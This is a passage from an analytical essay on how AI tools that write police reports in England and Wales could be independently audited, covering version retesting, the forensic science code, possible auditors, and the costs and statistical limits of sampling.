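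Auditors could retest each new version without starting again by running it on a set of recordings for which they have already agreed the facts. They would have to run each recording several times, because the same input can produce different drafts, which is why Calder and colleagues think reliability needs a statistical test. They would also have to keep the recordings private because, as Calder and colleagues point out, test material can leak into the data developers use for training, and a model trained on that material will score better on the test than it would on new recordings. If the new drafts are noticeably different, the auditors would also need to retest how well officers review them.

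Axon assesses its tool every quarter, according to the ecda minutes. These assessments are useful, but the supplier runs them itself. Retesting also helps little if a force does not record which version of the tool wrote each report, a gap that Calder and colleagues list among their risks.

Version records matter even more when a test uncovers an old fault. If auditors discovered that one version of a tool had, for four months, assigned words to the wrong speaker whenever two people talked at once, the police would need to find every record written with that version. Prosecutors would then have to work out which cases the fault could have affected and tell the defendants, including those who had pleaded guilty.

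Forensic units already have part of this duty. Once a unit confirms a failure that could affect an investigation or a trial, it must notify the Regulator as soon as possible, even if a long review is still under way. It must also assess the effect on cases it has already reported. The Regulator warns that one flawed method can lead to a review of thousands of results. No comparable scheme seems to exist for report-writing tools. Even with one, a notice would help a past defendant less if the police had already deleted the recording.

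### Could the forensic code cover these tools?

The Forensic Science Regulator's code has much of what an audit of AI-written records needs. Methods that rely on interpretation should be tested against data for which the truth is known. Somebody who neither developed the method nor ran the tests must evaluate the results. The forensic unit must produce a short plain-language statement of the method's strengths and limitations, and keep the validation records for 30 years after it last uses the method. Commercial confidentiality does not override disclosure to the defence, and a supplier's refusal to disclose may prevent a unit from using the method. The Regulator can also investigate a unit and issue a compliance notice.

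But the code applies only to certain activities, such as DNA analysis, fingerprint comparison and extracting data from phones. It does not list writing police reports, and it lists speech and audio analysis but does not yet apply to it. Ministers and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve an extension.

The code also has two weaknesses that would remain if it were extended. The person who evaluates a method can work for the organisation that wants to use it, if she can show enough independence. Evidence that breaches the code can also still be used in court. The CPS's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code* tells prosecutors not to reject evidence just because it fails to comply, since in many cases the breach will affect only its weight. That is reasonable for a DNA result that another laboratory can check, but it would be less reassuring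 for an AI-written statement whose source recording no longer exists.

### Who could do it?

An independent auditor neither sells the tool nor depends on its results, which excludes Axon, the other suppliers, and any police force that has promised savings from the tool.

PoliceAI is the obvious body to organise an audit, but it would be poorly placed to judge the results. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) notes that the College of Policing hosts it and the Home Office funds it. Its job is both to test AI and to spread it through all 43 forces in England and Wales. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time speed up justice* reports that Murray has promised to explain how PoliceAI's chosen tools "work and are evaluated", and that the first version of a public register of police AI was due in autumn 2026.

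PoliceAI does not appear to have published an evaluation of any tool that writes records. The government's launch notice, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, describes a kidnapping case in which a trial of a tool cut the review of 800 hours of footage to three hours and led to an early guilty plea. That is a large saving of time, but the example does not show whether the tool missed anything in the footage.

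Universities can do the testing, but they need better access than Walley and Glasspoole-Bird had. The Hertfordshire project was paused during their study, and by the time they reported on the first version of ADA, a completely revised version was ready for trials. Their funding came through a grant to the police force, yet they published findings the force is unlikely to have welcomed. Police funding therefore does not rule out honest work, but an auditor should have the right to choose the sample and publish the results whatever they are.

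Britain has a precedent for using an outside laboratory. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested a named version of the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database. The government published a *Summary* (2025) of the software's accuracy and how fairly it treated different groups. Police reports are harder to assess than face matches, because a face either matches or does not. But the laboratory could supply the statistics while lawyers graded the errors.

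Elworthy (2026) reported in November, in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, that Cambridgeshire is setting up a group of independent experts to scrutinise police AI. A local panel like this can ask a force awkward questions about its error rates, but it is unlikely to have the staff to measure them.

Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that outsiders from universities, industry and charities design the tests and police forces supply the sensitive recordings. Some workshop participants even worried that police evaluators might sabotage a test to protect their jobs, so police involvement could bias the results against a tool as well as for it. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the human rights group Liberty, goes further and calls for compulsory independent testing before use, continuous monitoring afterwards and a regulator to enforce both. Compulsion helps because a force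 that can decline an audit is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result.

Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026. Its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026), mentions AI for note taking and transcription. The committee plans to examine whether new technologies deliver their intended benefits, and it could ask PoliceAI for error rates as well as time savings.

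### Costs and limits

If two reviewers each spend 45 minutes on a record, checking 300 records takes 450 hours and checking 3,000 takes 4,500 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work, not counting the lawyers' time. An LLM could save time by flagging possible discrepancies for people to check, but LLMs that evaluate other LLMs have biases too, as Calder and colleagues note. Auditors would have to measure how many errors the LLM missed. Better-designed records would also make checking faster. For video summaries, workshop participants preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, and the time stamps let a reviewer go straight to the right moment.

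Testing also intrudes on people's privacy. The recordings include people on some of the worst days of their lives, and a victim may be too distressed to consent to their use in a test. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that police may need a legal basis other than consent, and that live testing should start with less sensitive crimes such as shoplifting. That is sensible as long as nobody treats the shoplifting results as evidence of how the tool performs in sexual offence cases.

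Even an excellent audit gives only an error rate, which cannot establish whether a particular record is true. A prosecutor who used the audit to settle a dispute about a single sentence would be repeating the argument that Horizon's good overall record showed the figures in a particular case were correct.

Small forces could not run a full audit alone. The problem is worse in the United States, where about three quarters of police agencies have fewer than 25 officers. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Justice to test every new product and major update centrally and share the results, much as a federal institute already does for facial recognition. In England and Wales, one national audit would cost very little compared with PoliceAI's £75 million budget. Ogbonna and colleagues also want PoliceAI to set up a shared store of anonymised or artificial test data, so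 that each force doesn't have to build its own.

Each force would then only have to check that the national result holds locally. Finding no errors in a random sample of 60 records would rule out only error rates above about 5%, which is far too weak to approve a tool. But if the software misheard the local accent badly enough to cause errors in one record in ten, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of those records.
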